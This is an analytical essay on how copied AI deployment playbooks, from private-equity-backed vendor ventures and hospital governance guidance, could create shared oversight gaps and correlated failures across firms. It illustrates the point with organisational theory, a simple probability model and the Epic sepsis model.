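# Copied AI deployment playbooks and the risk of correlated failures across firms

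## Why firms copy one another, and when their failures coincide

A deployment playbook is a set of steps, roles, controls and templates that more than one organisation adopts for putting artificial intelligence (AI) into use. AI companies write playbooks for their customers, consultancies sell them, accreditors and supervisors publish guidance that serves the same purpose, and firms borrow from each other. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and the vendor is the company that supplies it.

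Copying a playbook usually makes sense for the individual deployer. A small hospital or regional bank that designed its own safeguards from scratch would probably do worse than one that adopted a competent template. The risk is to the field as a whole, because a gap in the template can be passed on to every adopter, and many of them may then fail together. Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if firms failed independently. They can do damage out of proportion to their number. When one hospital's systems go down, for example, ambulances drive to the next hospital, but that doesn't help if its systems are down too.

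Sociologists have studied why organisations become alike for half a century. Which similarities are needed for them to fail together is a separate question, mostly about probability.

### What a playbook contains

A playbook usually specifies what the AI may do, how the deployer tests it before deployment, who approves it, who monitors it afterwards, how updates are introduced, and what staff do when something goes wrong.

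A hypothetical hospital wants software to draft discharge letters, from which family doctors learn what happened to a patient and which medicines to continue. The hospital follows a consultancy's template. The software may draft letters, but a doctor signs them. Before launch, clinicians compare 200 drafts based on last year's records with the letters doctors wrote, and mark every false statement. The medical director, a lawyer and the head of IT sign a one-page approval. After launch, a nurse checks 20 letters a month for false statements. The vendor's updates install automatically overnight. Staff report errors on a web form, and the IT department can switch the software off.

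None of this is careless, but no one checks for what a letter leaves out. A draft that omits a blood thinner contains no false statement, so it passes the test before launch and the nurse's monthly check, and a busy doctor may well sign it. This is an oversight gap, meaning a kind of error or misuse that a deployer's checks would not catch. The gap can be harmless for years, until something makes the software omit medicines. If forty hospitals bought the template, most of them probably have the gap, except for the few where a pharmacist thought to add a check.

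### Why organisations grow alike

The standard account of why firms copy one another comes from DiMaggio and Powell (1983), who set out in *The Iron Cage Revisited* to explain the "startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices". They looked at organisational fields, meaning all the organisations that together make up a recognised area of life, such as publishing or public television. They argued that competition and the need for efficiency drove less and less of the change in such fields, and that other processes made organisations more alike "without necessarily making them more efficient". This process is called isomorphism. Early adopters of a practice may well take it up because it works, but DiMaggio and Powell argued that past some threshold, adopting it brings legitimacy rather than better performance.

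They described three mechanisms and gave conditions for each. In coercive isomorphism, organisations become more alike under pressure from law, supervisors, owners or powerful customers. They expected an organisation to resemble another more closely the more it depends on that organisation, and the more its resources come from a single source. Across a field, they expected more similarity where organisations all rely on a few similar sources of support and where they deal often with the state. A bank whose supervisor examines its models and a company with a single owner both fit this pattern.

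Mimetic isomorphism happens when uncertain organisations copy those that seem successful. The conditions for it are an unclear link between means and ends, ambiguous goals and a technology that is not yet well understood. The fewer alternative models organisations in a field can see, the faster they should converge. AI deployers fit these conditions rather well. Few could say which of their checks prevent which failures, and "using AI responsibly" is a very ambiguous goal.

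Normative isomorphism works through shared training, professions, consultants and accreditation. DiMaggio and Powell expected more of it in highly professionalised fields and among organisations that choose managers by their academic credentials. Two risk officers who took the same course will tend to write the same policy, even if neither has seen the other's.

All three can act on one organisation at once. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells a case that DiMaggio and Powell watched at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government funding it relied on. The station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington, it was unsure what to do, and employees in its industry moved from one broadcaster to another. Consultants proposed replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure,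 and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went. An adviser who gives the same playbook to a hundred clients can likewise make them alike, even if none of them looks at what the others do.

In a lecture that reused the title *The Iron Cage Revisited* forty years later, Powell (2023) summarised the argument in 75 words, and his summary is stricter than the way people often use the theory. Where competition is fierce and selects strongly on performance, organisations in the same niche will grow alike without the three mechanisms. The mechanisms matter where competition is weaker or selects less on performance, and only if the organisations belong to a well-structured field and meet at least one further condition: they face a common source of regulation,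 success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or a profession or certifier operates among them. Hospitals and banks easily meet these conditions. A bakery chain, a law firm and a shipyard that use the same chatbot are hardly a field, and the theory gives little reason to expect their oversight to converge unless they also share a vendor or a consultant.

Powell also listed objections he would raise if he reviewed the paper today. Among other things, he asked whether similar mechanisms explain how organisations come to differ, and what happens when the three pressures conflict. An accreditor may want slow, documented approval while a software vendor wants customers using its product within a month. Hospitals facing both demands could well adopt different approval processes.

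### Why likeness is weak evidence of copying

Researchers cite the theory much more often than they test it. Powell gave the paper's Google Scholar citation count as 67,878, but told his audience not to trust the source. Mizruchi and Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, looked at how researchers had used the theory. They found 26 articles that tried to measure and test its mechanisms. Only two covered all three, and researchers focused mostly on mimicry.

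That selectiveness seriously weakens the evidence, because the different mechanisms have similar effects. A researcher who measures only mimicry and finds that firms grew alike will tend to credit mimicry, even though a regulator or a shared consultant could have produced the same result. Researchers have also confused cause and effect. Boxenbaum points out in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that diffusion entered the theory as a mechanism that leads to isomorphism, but many later studies reversed that order. Similarity between organisations does not show that a practice spread, even though the spread of practices can produce it.

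Two banks that both keep a log of AI errors may have copied each other, but they may also have followed the same law or had the same sensible idea independently. A record of who adopted what after whom, and through which adviser, would be better evidence of copying. Shared oddities also help, because firms are less likely to arrive at them independently. Forty hospitals that all test on exactly 200 records and all forget to check for omissions look more like copiers than forty hospitals that all require a signature. However, omissions are hard for anyone to notice, so hospitals that never saw a shared template might neglect them as well. Some gaps are common because people share blind spots, and those gaps would remain even if every firm wrote its own playbook.

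### Paper and practice

Even when firms really do copy one another, they may also do so only on paper. Meyer and Rowan (*Institutionalized Organizations*, 1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes on paper) from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations adopt much of this structure because outsiders regard it as proper, whether or not it helps the work. No Smoking signs protect an organisation from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Economic forecasts make a company's plans more respectable to investors, almost regardless of whether anyone reads them.

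Such rules are too general to fit the particulars of daily work, so following them to the letter gets in the way, but an organisation that openly refuses them loses support. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations deal with this by decoupling: they adopt a practice on paper while daily work goes on differently. Managers delegate to professionals and keep goals vague. They also make inspection ceremonial, because a thorough inspection would put the mismatch on record. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this by accepting credentials at face value, since that makes for a steadier relationship than checking would.

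Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. In their account, committed staff keep up appearances and also work hard to make things turn out right in practice. They expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product, which is easier with a car than with a high school graduate. AI oversight seems closer to schooling, because hardly anyone outside a firm can see whether the committee that approved a chatbot did its job, even though anyone can see whether the chatbot gave an answer.

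Decoupling could either reduce or increase the risk from copied playbooks. Meyer and Rowan wrote that organisations in one industry tend to have similar formal structures but "may show much diversity in actual practice". If that holds here, forty hospitals with one template may check letters in forty ways, and the gap in the template matters less than it seems to, because some of their nurses compare the letter with the drug chart. But decoupling could equally leave all forty hospitals with a signed policy and no working check, which is a much bigger shared gap than the one in the template. People can only tell these situations apart by watching the work, not by reading the policies.

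### Four ways to fail in the same week

Suppose two hypothetical hospitals, Northfield and Eastbrook, both send out letters that omit patients' blood thinners in the same week of March. Assume at first that they have nothing relevant in common. They bought drafting software from different vendors, check the letters in different ways, and exchange no patients. Northfield's software failed on a new ward code and Eastbrook's on a badly scanned form. The matching failures are a coincidence, and such coincidences will happen given enough hospitals and weeks.

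If the two hospitals instead use the same vendor and everything else stays the same, a faulty update that the vendor ships on Monday night leaves the drug out of both hospitals' letters by Tuesday. Both failures come from a shared component, meaning a model, vendor or piece of software that several firms use. A field is a monoculture when most of its decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems.

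If the hospitals again use different vendors but both follow the consultancy's template, their reviewers look for false statements and never for omissions. When the body that runs the national drug list changes how it records blood thinners, the two unrelated programs could both misread the new entries without either hospital's reviewers noticing. The hospitals are now linked by a shared practice, which means the same way of testing, supervising, updating or limiting AI, whatever component they use.

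In the final case, the two firms use different vendors and different checks, but Northfield transfers patients to Eastbrook. Northfield's defective letter goes with the patient, and Eastbrook's software uses it to write its own letter. This is contagion, because one firm's failure causes the other's, whereas with a shared component or practice both fail from a common cause.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A second vendor would not have helped with the drug list, and better reviewers at Eastbrook might have stopped the contagion without any change at Northfield. Real incidents often combine these causes. If the faulty update reached only the hospitals that install updates without a trial, the failure required both the shared vendor and the shared habit, so changing either would have prevented it.

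A shared gap also needs a common trigger to make failures coincide, such as the new drug list that affected both hospitals at once in the example. If each hospital's software had dropped medicines for its own local reasons, in different months, the same gap would have let the errors through, but the failures would have been scattered across the year. For an insurer that does not yet know whether the template has a gap, however, a failure at one of the forty hospitals suggests a higher risk at all of them, even if the failures come months apart.

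Much of the existing vocabulary for these risks classifies them by model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, start from finance, where one well-known definition of systemic risk describes contagion, meaning successive losses along a chain of institutions. They add that AI and large platforms create common exposures that the older definitions do not fully capture. Their scheme has four levels. Single-model risks come from wide adoption of one system, and multi-model risks arise when several systems fail together, for instance because their makers trained them on similar data. The other two levels cover AI built into large platforms and AI built into institutions such as courts, police forces or finance. Hacker and colleagues mention independent services with identical failure modes, which comes close to the drug-list case, but none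 of the four levels is defined by how deployers test and supervise what they buy. Two hospitals with unrelated models and identical blind spots in their reviews would therefore be hard to place.

### What correlation does to the number of failures

Let each of *n* firms fail in a given period with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two firms' failures. Score each firm 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of those *n* variances plus the covariances of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, each of which equals *rp*(1 − *p*). Collecting terms gives

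Variance of the number of failures = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The average number of failures is *np* whatever the value of *r*. Correlation changes only the spread, but the correlation is multiplied by the number of other firms, so even small correlations matter. With 100 firms, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance, though nobody would notice it by comparing two firms. As *n* grows, the variance of the *share* of firms that fail approaches *rp*(1 − *p*) instead of zero.

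If 100 firms each have a 2% chance of failing in a period, two fail on average. If they fail independently, the number of failures has a variance of 1.96 and a standard deviation of 1.4, and ten or more firms fail in the same period about once every 29,000 periods.

Now suppose the firms share an oversight gap. In 1% of periods an event triggers it, and each firm then fails with probability one half. To keep the average at two failures per period, each firm's chance of failing in the other 99% of periods must fall to about 1.5%. The correlation between any two firms is then roughly 0.12, the variance rises to 25 and the standard deviation to 5. Ten or more firms now fail in about one period in 100. Nearly all of these are periods when the gap is triggered, in which about fifty firms typically fail.

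Very different patterns of failure can have the same average and variance. A different trigger might arrive far more often, in 14.7% of periods, and cause each firm to fail with a probability of only 13.6%, with no failures at other times. The average would again be two and the variance again 25.

| | Average failures | Standard deviation | Ten or more fail | Thirty or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
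| Independent firms | 2 | 1.4 | once in 29,000 periods | practically never |
| Rare, severe trigger | 2 | 5 | once in 100 | once in 100 |
| Frequent, mild trigger | 2 | 5 | once in 8 | about once in 390,000 |

Anyone who reports a correlation for a real field should therefore say what kind of trigger causes it. Frequent, mild triggers are a nuisance, but firms can learn from them. A rare, severe trigger has a 90% chance of never appearing in ten periods. Until it does, the field looks slightly better than one with independent firms, with about 1.5 failures per period instead of two, and no failures in about 22% of periods instead of 13%. A good track record over a few years is therefore very little evidence that a field has no such trigger.

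Whether clustering is bad depends on how total cost grows with the number of failures. If each failure costs the same however many others there are, the average cost is identical in all three rows, and clustering matters only to people who dislike variation. If cost rises faster than the number of failures, clustering matters a lot. As an illustration, if total cost equals the square of the number of firms that fail, the average cost is about 6 units with independent firms and 29 with either trigger.

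Holding the average at two also leaves out the reason firms adopt playbooks, which is to fail less often. If the playbook halves each firm's chance of failure to 1% and the same rare trigger remains, an average of one firm fails per period. Ten or more still fail in about one period in 100, and the average squared cost is 26, more than four times the figure for independent firms that fail twice as often. If costs simply added up, the same playbook would be a clear improvement. All of these inputs are made up, and estimating *r* for a real field would take a long record of failures. But the example shows how a playbook could be good for each firm that adopts it and bad for the field.

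### The five premises

The argument from copied playbooks to a case for more variety depends on five premises, all of which must be true. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

1. Firms copy playbooks. AI companies' deployment arms and the firms that private-equity funds own are the plainest test, since there one supplier or one owner can push the same method into many businesses. Hospital accreditation and bank supervision test it where the pressure comes from outside the market. Likeness alone will not do as evidence, for the reasons that Mizruchi and Fein's count suggests.

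2. The gaps travel with the playbooks. This fails if adopters repair what they borrow, or if daily practice varies behind identical paperwork. The playbooks behind the certificate of the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, bear on it, as does bank supervisors' guidance on model risk. So do two controls that many firms now take for granted: having a person review the AI's decision, and having one AI model check another.

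3. Shared gaps make failures coincide. Here a common trigger is necessary, and the rival explanations are a shared component and contagion. Model-on-model checking matters again, because a checker that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks is a gap that many firms could have at once. One vendor's hiring tests at 156 employers show what a shared component does. The breach of Salesloft's Drift chatbot in 2025 and the worldwide outage after a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 are cases in which component, contagion and practice need pulling apart.

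4. Coinciding failures cost more than the same number of scattered ones. The CrowdStrike outage is some evidence on this. Insurers have money riding on it, and their exclusions for AI losses that strike many clients at once are a sign of what they believe.

5. Practice diversity, meaning variation between firms in how they deploy and oversee AI, lowers that cost at an acceptable price. The price includes worse playbooks at some firms and more work for supervisors who have to understand them all. Meyer and Rowan would add another item. An organisation that departs from the accepted structure lacks an acceptable account of itself, and is easier to accuse of negligence when something goes wrong, even if its own way of doing things was the better one.

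## AI companies' deployment arms and the firms owned by private equity

Private-equity funds buy companies, try to make them more profitable and usually sell them again within a few years. One fund can own dozens of businesses and replace the managers of any of them, so deployment playbooks should spread more readily among those businesses than among other firms. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, each announced a venture with such funds to deploy its AI models in companies, especially midsized ones.

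Both ventures sell the work of forward deployed engineers. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, defines the role as a software engineer who alternates between customers' teams and the supplier's core product team. The software company Palantir did the most to shape the role, and until 2016 it had more forward deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers. Engineers who alternate this way can copy what worked at one client by taking it to the product team and to the next client.

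### The two ventures

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls, on May 11 with more than $4 billion (OpenAI, 2026). The new company's 19 partners include the investment firms TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield, the Spanish bank BBVA, and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. OpenAI says the investment and consulting partners "sponsor" more than 2,000 businesses. Investors can probably instruct fewer companies than that, because "sponsor" is a looser word than "own".

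The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reported that OpenAI guaranteed the private-equity backers a return of 17.5% a year for five years, and that the backers agreed in exchange to make their companies available as customers. OpenAI mentioned neither term in its announcement.

To staff the venture, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A second deal, for Northslope, would bring the total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. In late July the venture was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour companies that had long worked with OpenAI, according to Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

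Anthropic (2026) announced its own venture a week before OpenAI did, with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as founding partners and Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, GIC and Sequoia Capital as further investors. Goldman Sachs has invested in both ventures. Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Anthropic each pledged about $300 million of the $1.5 billion in Anthropic's venture, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). The venture bought the services firm Fractional AI in May and took the name Ode with Anthropic in July, with Fractional's founders in charge (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). In August, when it had about 160 people, it bought a second firm, Casper Studios.

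Ode had several dozen clients by November, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a report in The Information. About half of the clients belonged to Ode's investors, including at least six owned by Blackstone. Anthropic had spoken of a network of "hundreds of companies", so the investors have brought in only a small share of their companies so far. Either they are not ordering their companies to sign up, or Ode has too few engineers to serve them. Le Fil IA names the shortage of engineers as the main limit on the business.

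### From diagnostic to production system

According to The Next Web, buyout firms have a "structural ability to mandate adoption", which would be a clear case of coercive isomorphism. In the joint announcement of Anthropic's venture, however, the owners spoke of value and access, never of requirements. They may not need to give explicit orders, because finance chiefs can infer what the owners want. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that funds were already pressing the finance chiefs of their companies to build AI into planning, forecasting and reporting, and that a company without it risks a lower price when the fund sells.

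OpenAI says a typical engagement starts with a diagnostic of where AI could create the most value. Its engineers then choose a few workflows with the client's leaders and operating teams. Consultants are well placed to influence this choice. Bain & Company (2026) gives its private-equity clients and their companies priority access to its joint work with the Deployment Company, and lists the aims as growth, automation, lower costs and better supply chains. One of its executives added that the companies that deploy AI fastest and best will "pull away from their competitors". Managers who believe this have reason to watch their rivals and to hurry.

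Owners can also influence what counts as success. Blackstone prefers to pay Ode through performance bonuses, which usually depend on the operating profit of a particular division. Such a bonus gives Ode a reason to build a system that works this quarter, but little reason to add a check that would prevent one bad failure in ten years. This hardly matters for now, because fewer than 10% of Ode's clients pay bonuses and all of Blackstone's companies pay fixed fees. But Ode wants to raise that share.

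After the diagnostic and the choice of workflows, OpenAI's engineers work inside the client to design, build, test and launch the system, and connect the models to the client's data, tools and controls. Zhao describes one such project at BBVA, from OpenAI's in-house engineering programme. The bank's risk team had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, which included a group of AI agents that evaluated other agents' output. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The team's head recalled OpenAI telling them that this was the way to build such a tool.

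This is direct copying, since the bank replaced its own design with the supplier's and adopted a method of oversight along with it. The tool also got much better, at least by the bank's own figures, and BBVA is an investor in the Deployment Company. The account doesn't show that a second bank received the same design, but an engineer who had just seen it work would very likely suggest it.

Oversight is also a deliberate part of the package. OpenAI says its Enterprise Frontier Program provides engineers from the Deployment Company who help a client "design architectures, operationalize governance" and run the result. The pressure on clients comes more from expertise than from ownership. A midsized insurer with no AI engineers of its own can hardly dispute the advice of people who work alongside the model's makers.

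The relationship continues after launch. Anthropic wrote that Claude's capabilities change monthly or even weekly, and that Ode's systems would evolve with them from the first day. It did not say who would decide when a client's system moves to a new model and who tests it first. If every client followed the same rule for updates and it were too lax, a bad change could reach all of them in the same week.

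### What a "solution pattern" carries

OpenAI expects the venture to help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take the lessons to more organisations. Anthropic's venture similarly plans to develop deployment "templates" that make it easier to copy and paste strategies from one firm to another, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*. Both suppliers therefore want to reuse what they learn, which supports the first premise of the argument, but what they have actually reused is much less clear. The announcements contain no example of a pattern, so an outsider can't tell whether one includes test sets, approval rules and limits on what the AI may do, or only code.

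Engineers can see that a system is accurate, quick and popular with staff, but they usually can't see a gap in oversight. A pattern with a serious gap can therefore look just as effective as one without it, and may even look better because the missing check would have taken time. Picking the patterns that visibly succeed helps spread competent engineering but does little to remove rare failures.

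On the other hand, a supplier with many clients can discover a gap much sooner than any of them could alone. Suppose a gap has a 1% chance each month of causing a visible failure at any one client, independently of the others. A single firm would wait 100 months on average, or more than eight years, to discover it. A supplier with 50 such clients would see the first failure after about two and a half months on average, and could then fix the gap at the other 49. Shared playbooks have this advantage over home-made safeguards only if failures happen at different times. If the gap stays invisible until a common trigger arrives, the supplier learns of it when all 50 clients are exposed at once.

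The supplier also has to hear about the failure and be able to fix every copy. Ode's clients own the software it builds for them and can keep using it or resell it without paying royalties. One client, LogicGate, which sells risk and compliance software, paid Ode a fee in the low millions of dollars for an agent that cut customer onboarding from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate is now selling that agent to other companies, so a defect in the design could reach firms that Ode has never dealt with. Anthropic's engineering team prefers to keep ownership of the software it builds and license it, a condition that some companies have refused. Licensing would make it easier both to repair and to break every copy at once.

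### Do firms adopt AI because others do?

The copying described so far runs through a supplier, an owner or a consultant. It is harder to establish whether managers also copy their peers, because firms that adopt AI in the same year may each have responded to the same better models. Economists call this the reflection problem. A firm's behaviour moves with its group's average whether the group influences the firm or both respond to something else.

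OpenAI and Anthropic announced very similar companies a week apart, and Amazon's cloud business has since put $1 billion into an organisation of embedded engineers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* (2026). One may have copied another, but all three also had customers who were struggling to get value from AI, and Palantir had already shown one way to help such customers.

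Several figures point to incentives or pressure to adopt AI, but don't establish that adopters imitate one another. Lichtenberg writes that 85% of buyers now consider AI-enabled finance functions when they value a company, but doesn't give the sample. Taken at face value, the figure means a finance chief could install AI to raise the company's price without ever looking at another firm. Iwuanyanwu's 2021 study of listed American companies comes closer to evidence of imitation. As Endacott and Leonardi summarise it in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, organisations were more likely to invest in AI when they felt pressure to satisfy customers and become more competitive. But firms can feel pressure from rivals without copying them, and the summary gives no effect size.

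Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026), in *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, reviewed 197 scholarly articles and sorted the drivers of adoption into three groups: individual employees' trust, fears and traits; the design of workflows; and the organisation's own actions, such as training and better data. The groups do not include what other firms do. They also assume that the organisation is already willing to use AI, so the review leaves out the decision whether to use it, where imitation would matter most.

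According to the consultancy McKinsey, about 90% of surveyed companies have invested in AI, but fewer than 40% report measurable gains. DiMaggio and Powell would expect such a gap in a field where firms adopt a practice because it has become the proper thing to do. But the gap could also come from firms that invest early and expect the gains later.

None of these figures measures a peer effect, the amount by which one firm's adoption raises another's chance of adopting. Measuring one requires something that pushes some firms to adopt and affects their peers only through them. The shortage of engineers might provide it. If a venture has more willing clients than teams and serves them in a partly random order, a researcher can compare the rivals of companies served early with the rivals of companies served late. Earlier adoption among the first group would suggest peer influence, though those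 rivals could be reacting to tougher competition rather than imitating.

Even a large peer effect on adoption would only partly support the premise, which concerns how firms test and supervise AI rather than whether they use it. In McKinsey's survey, 88% of organisations already use AI regularly in at least one function, so using it no longer distinguishes a firm much from its peers. Two banks could buy AI in the same month because each feared falling behind the other, yet supervise it in entirely different ways.

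### When the tool itself makes work alike

Endacott and Leonardi describe how organisations can converge without any copying by managers. An AI tool that makes decisions on its users' behalf can change how they work from inside the organisation, and they may not notice. They call this endogenous isomorphism, in contrast to the three classic kinds of isomorphism, which start with pressure from outside.

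The argument is that the tool learns from the pooled data of all its users, because one firm's data are too sparse (aggregation), and then picks the action most likely to produce the outcome its developers chose (optimisation). The result suits the average user, and everyone else moves towards that average. For example, predictive text in email suggests "this finds you well" to a writer who types "I hope", and over time more emails contain that phrase.

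The evidence comes from a company, called Time Wizards in the study, that was developing an AI agent to schedule meetings by email. Researchers interviewed five of its developers and fifteen users, and spoke to thirteen of the users again six to nine months later. Users would have liked an agent that learned their own habits, but the developers had trained it on everyone's meetings, to book as many as possible. A large share of the customers were salespeople, and users in other jobs found their calendars filling up like a salesperson's. A man at a start-up who had done a lot of creative work alone now had more meetings with strangers. A government official met people he would not have chosen to meet, and learned to block out time for his own work before the agent could fill it.

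The case shows the mechanism at work but provides little evidence of its size. It covers one product and relies on users' own accounts. Endacott and Leonardi did not measure whether the users' organisations became more alike, and the official's blocked-out hours show that people can resist. The two researchers also concede that critics might see only the spread of a practice, not the deeper institutional change that DiMaggio and Powell meant.

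*Algorithmic isomorphism*, a 2025 Esade working paper, defines its title as a process in which deep learning algorithms, not human agency, determine organisational forms. This theoretical claim seems too strong as a description of 2026, because people at TPG, Bain and BBVA are making many of the decisions.

A more modest version of the claim is relevant to oversight. If forty compliance officers ask the same model to draft their AI policy, they will probably get similar drafts with similar omissions, even if none of them has seen a consultant's template or another firm's policy. This is an extrapolation from calendars, since nobody at Time Wizards' clients was writing safety rules.

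### The case for the embedded engineer

Defenders of the ventures can reply that the ventures make firms' systems less alike than the alternatives do. Ordinary software is the same for every buyer, while Ode provides engineers who study how each client works. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to documentation, coding and insurers' approvals. The engineers sit down with clinicians and IT staff and build tools around their existing routines. LogicGate's chief executive gave a similar reason for choosing Ode with Anthropic, saying that an agent needs context and that the company's own experience, data and practices set it apart.

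Midsized firms, such as the community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems that Anthropic mentions, also lack the people to deploy AI themselves. For a bank with four IT staff, the realistic alternative to Ode's playbook is often an employee pasting customer files into a chatbot. Blackstone's head of operations said he liked that Ode's team consisted of senior engineers and not "a bunch of kids who just learned AI". *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) describes Ode as using Anthropic's models where possible and rivals' models where not, so its clients need not all depend on the same model.

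This case is convincing on skills but weaker on variety, because a system can fit a client's work perfectly while the method for checking it comes straight from the last project. In Anthropic's example, the clinicians decide what the tool should do, but the example does not cover who tests it, on what cases, or what happens when it is wrong. A clinic's staff will notice a tool that clashes with their shifts, but they are much less likely to notice a missing test for a failure that none of them has seen. Testing is also where an engineer would most naturally reuse old work.

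Ode also has an economic reason to reuse its work, because a firm with 160 people and several dozen clients can't start from nothing each time. *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) reports that Casper brought expertise in building "skills" (packaged instructions for a task) and "connectors" (links between Claude and a client's other software). Both are easy to reuse. In October Anthropic also announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers at its clients and partners by the end of 2027, which could do more to make deployments uniform than either venture. If these engineers learn one standard way to test and supervise an AI system, they will use it on thousands of projects that Ode never works on. If the course is good, most of those projects will be safer.

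### No record of shared failures

The companies' announcements and press accounts of the two ventures give no incident figures and report no case of two clients failing in the same way. This is only slightly reassuring, because OpenAI's venture was still picking its first customers in late July and Ode had dozens of clients in November. If only a rare event would expose a gap that all the clients shared, that event most likely has not happened yet.

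Testing the link between copied deployment patterns and correlated failures would require records of which clients received which pattern, what each client changed afterwards, and when and why their deployments failed. The ventures probably already know which clients received which pattern. The clients would have to supply the dates and causes of failures, and a fund that hopes to sell a company in two years has an obvious reason not to publish them.

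## Hospital governance playbooks and the Joint Commission certificate

American hospitals are starting to adopt AI playbooks that are public, unlike the templates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's ventures. Outsiders can therefore check which oversight gaps each control would close, and which it would pass on to every hospital that copies it. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit with more than 3,000 members, released eight governance playbooks on 27 May 2026. A few days later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate to go with them.

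### Who wrote the playbooks and what the certificate covers

According to CHAI (2026), more than 150 healthcare AI leaders helped write the playbooks, and over 100 organisations contributed, from academic medical centres to community clinics. The eight playbooks cover AI policy, organisational structures, resources, the lifecycle of an AI tool, risk assessment, data, outside suppliers and staff training. CHAI calls their content "baseline controls" and expects each hospital to adapt them to its own circumstances.

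The playbooks grew out of Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from September 2025. The two organisations planned from the start to base the playbooks on this guidance and the certificate on the playbooks, so an omission in the guidance could end up in all three. But with that many contributors, someone probably caught omissions that a single consultancy would have missed. For example, Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who took part, says in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that participants made sure the text named nurses among the people who should help govern AI.

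The certificate has standards for governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even one that the Joint Commission does not accredit (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Assessors look at how the organisation governs AI, but they do not validate individual products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*) or evaluate whether a use is appropriate (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026). A hospital could therefore earn the certificate while using a mediocre AI model, provided that its process for choosing and monitoring models met the standards.

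The assessment goes beyond paperwork. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, evaluation data and risk rating. The assessor then asked staff whether and how they used it.

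That is a decent defence against decoupling, but assessors can only pick tools that are in the inventory. The law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* reports that staff at 40% of hospitals use AI that nobody approved, and a review that starts from the inventory would miss those tools.

### The Epic sepsis model

The most important control in the playbooks is probably local validation, which means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients before relying on it.

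Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if they get antibiotics and fluids quickly. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its software that repeatedly scores inpatients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) was published. The study compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

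Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because it trades missed cases against false alarms without changing the AUC.

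Hospitals elsewhere got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that evaluations of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. So the model may well have worked as advertised in some places, but a hospital that accepted the vendor's figures without checking them could not know whether the model worked that well there.

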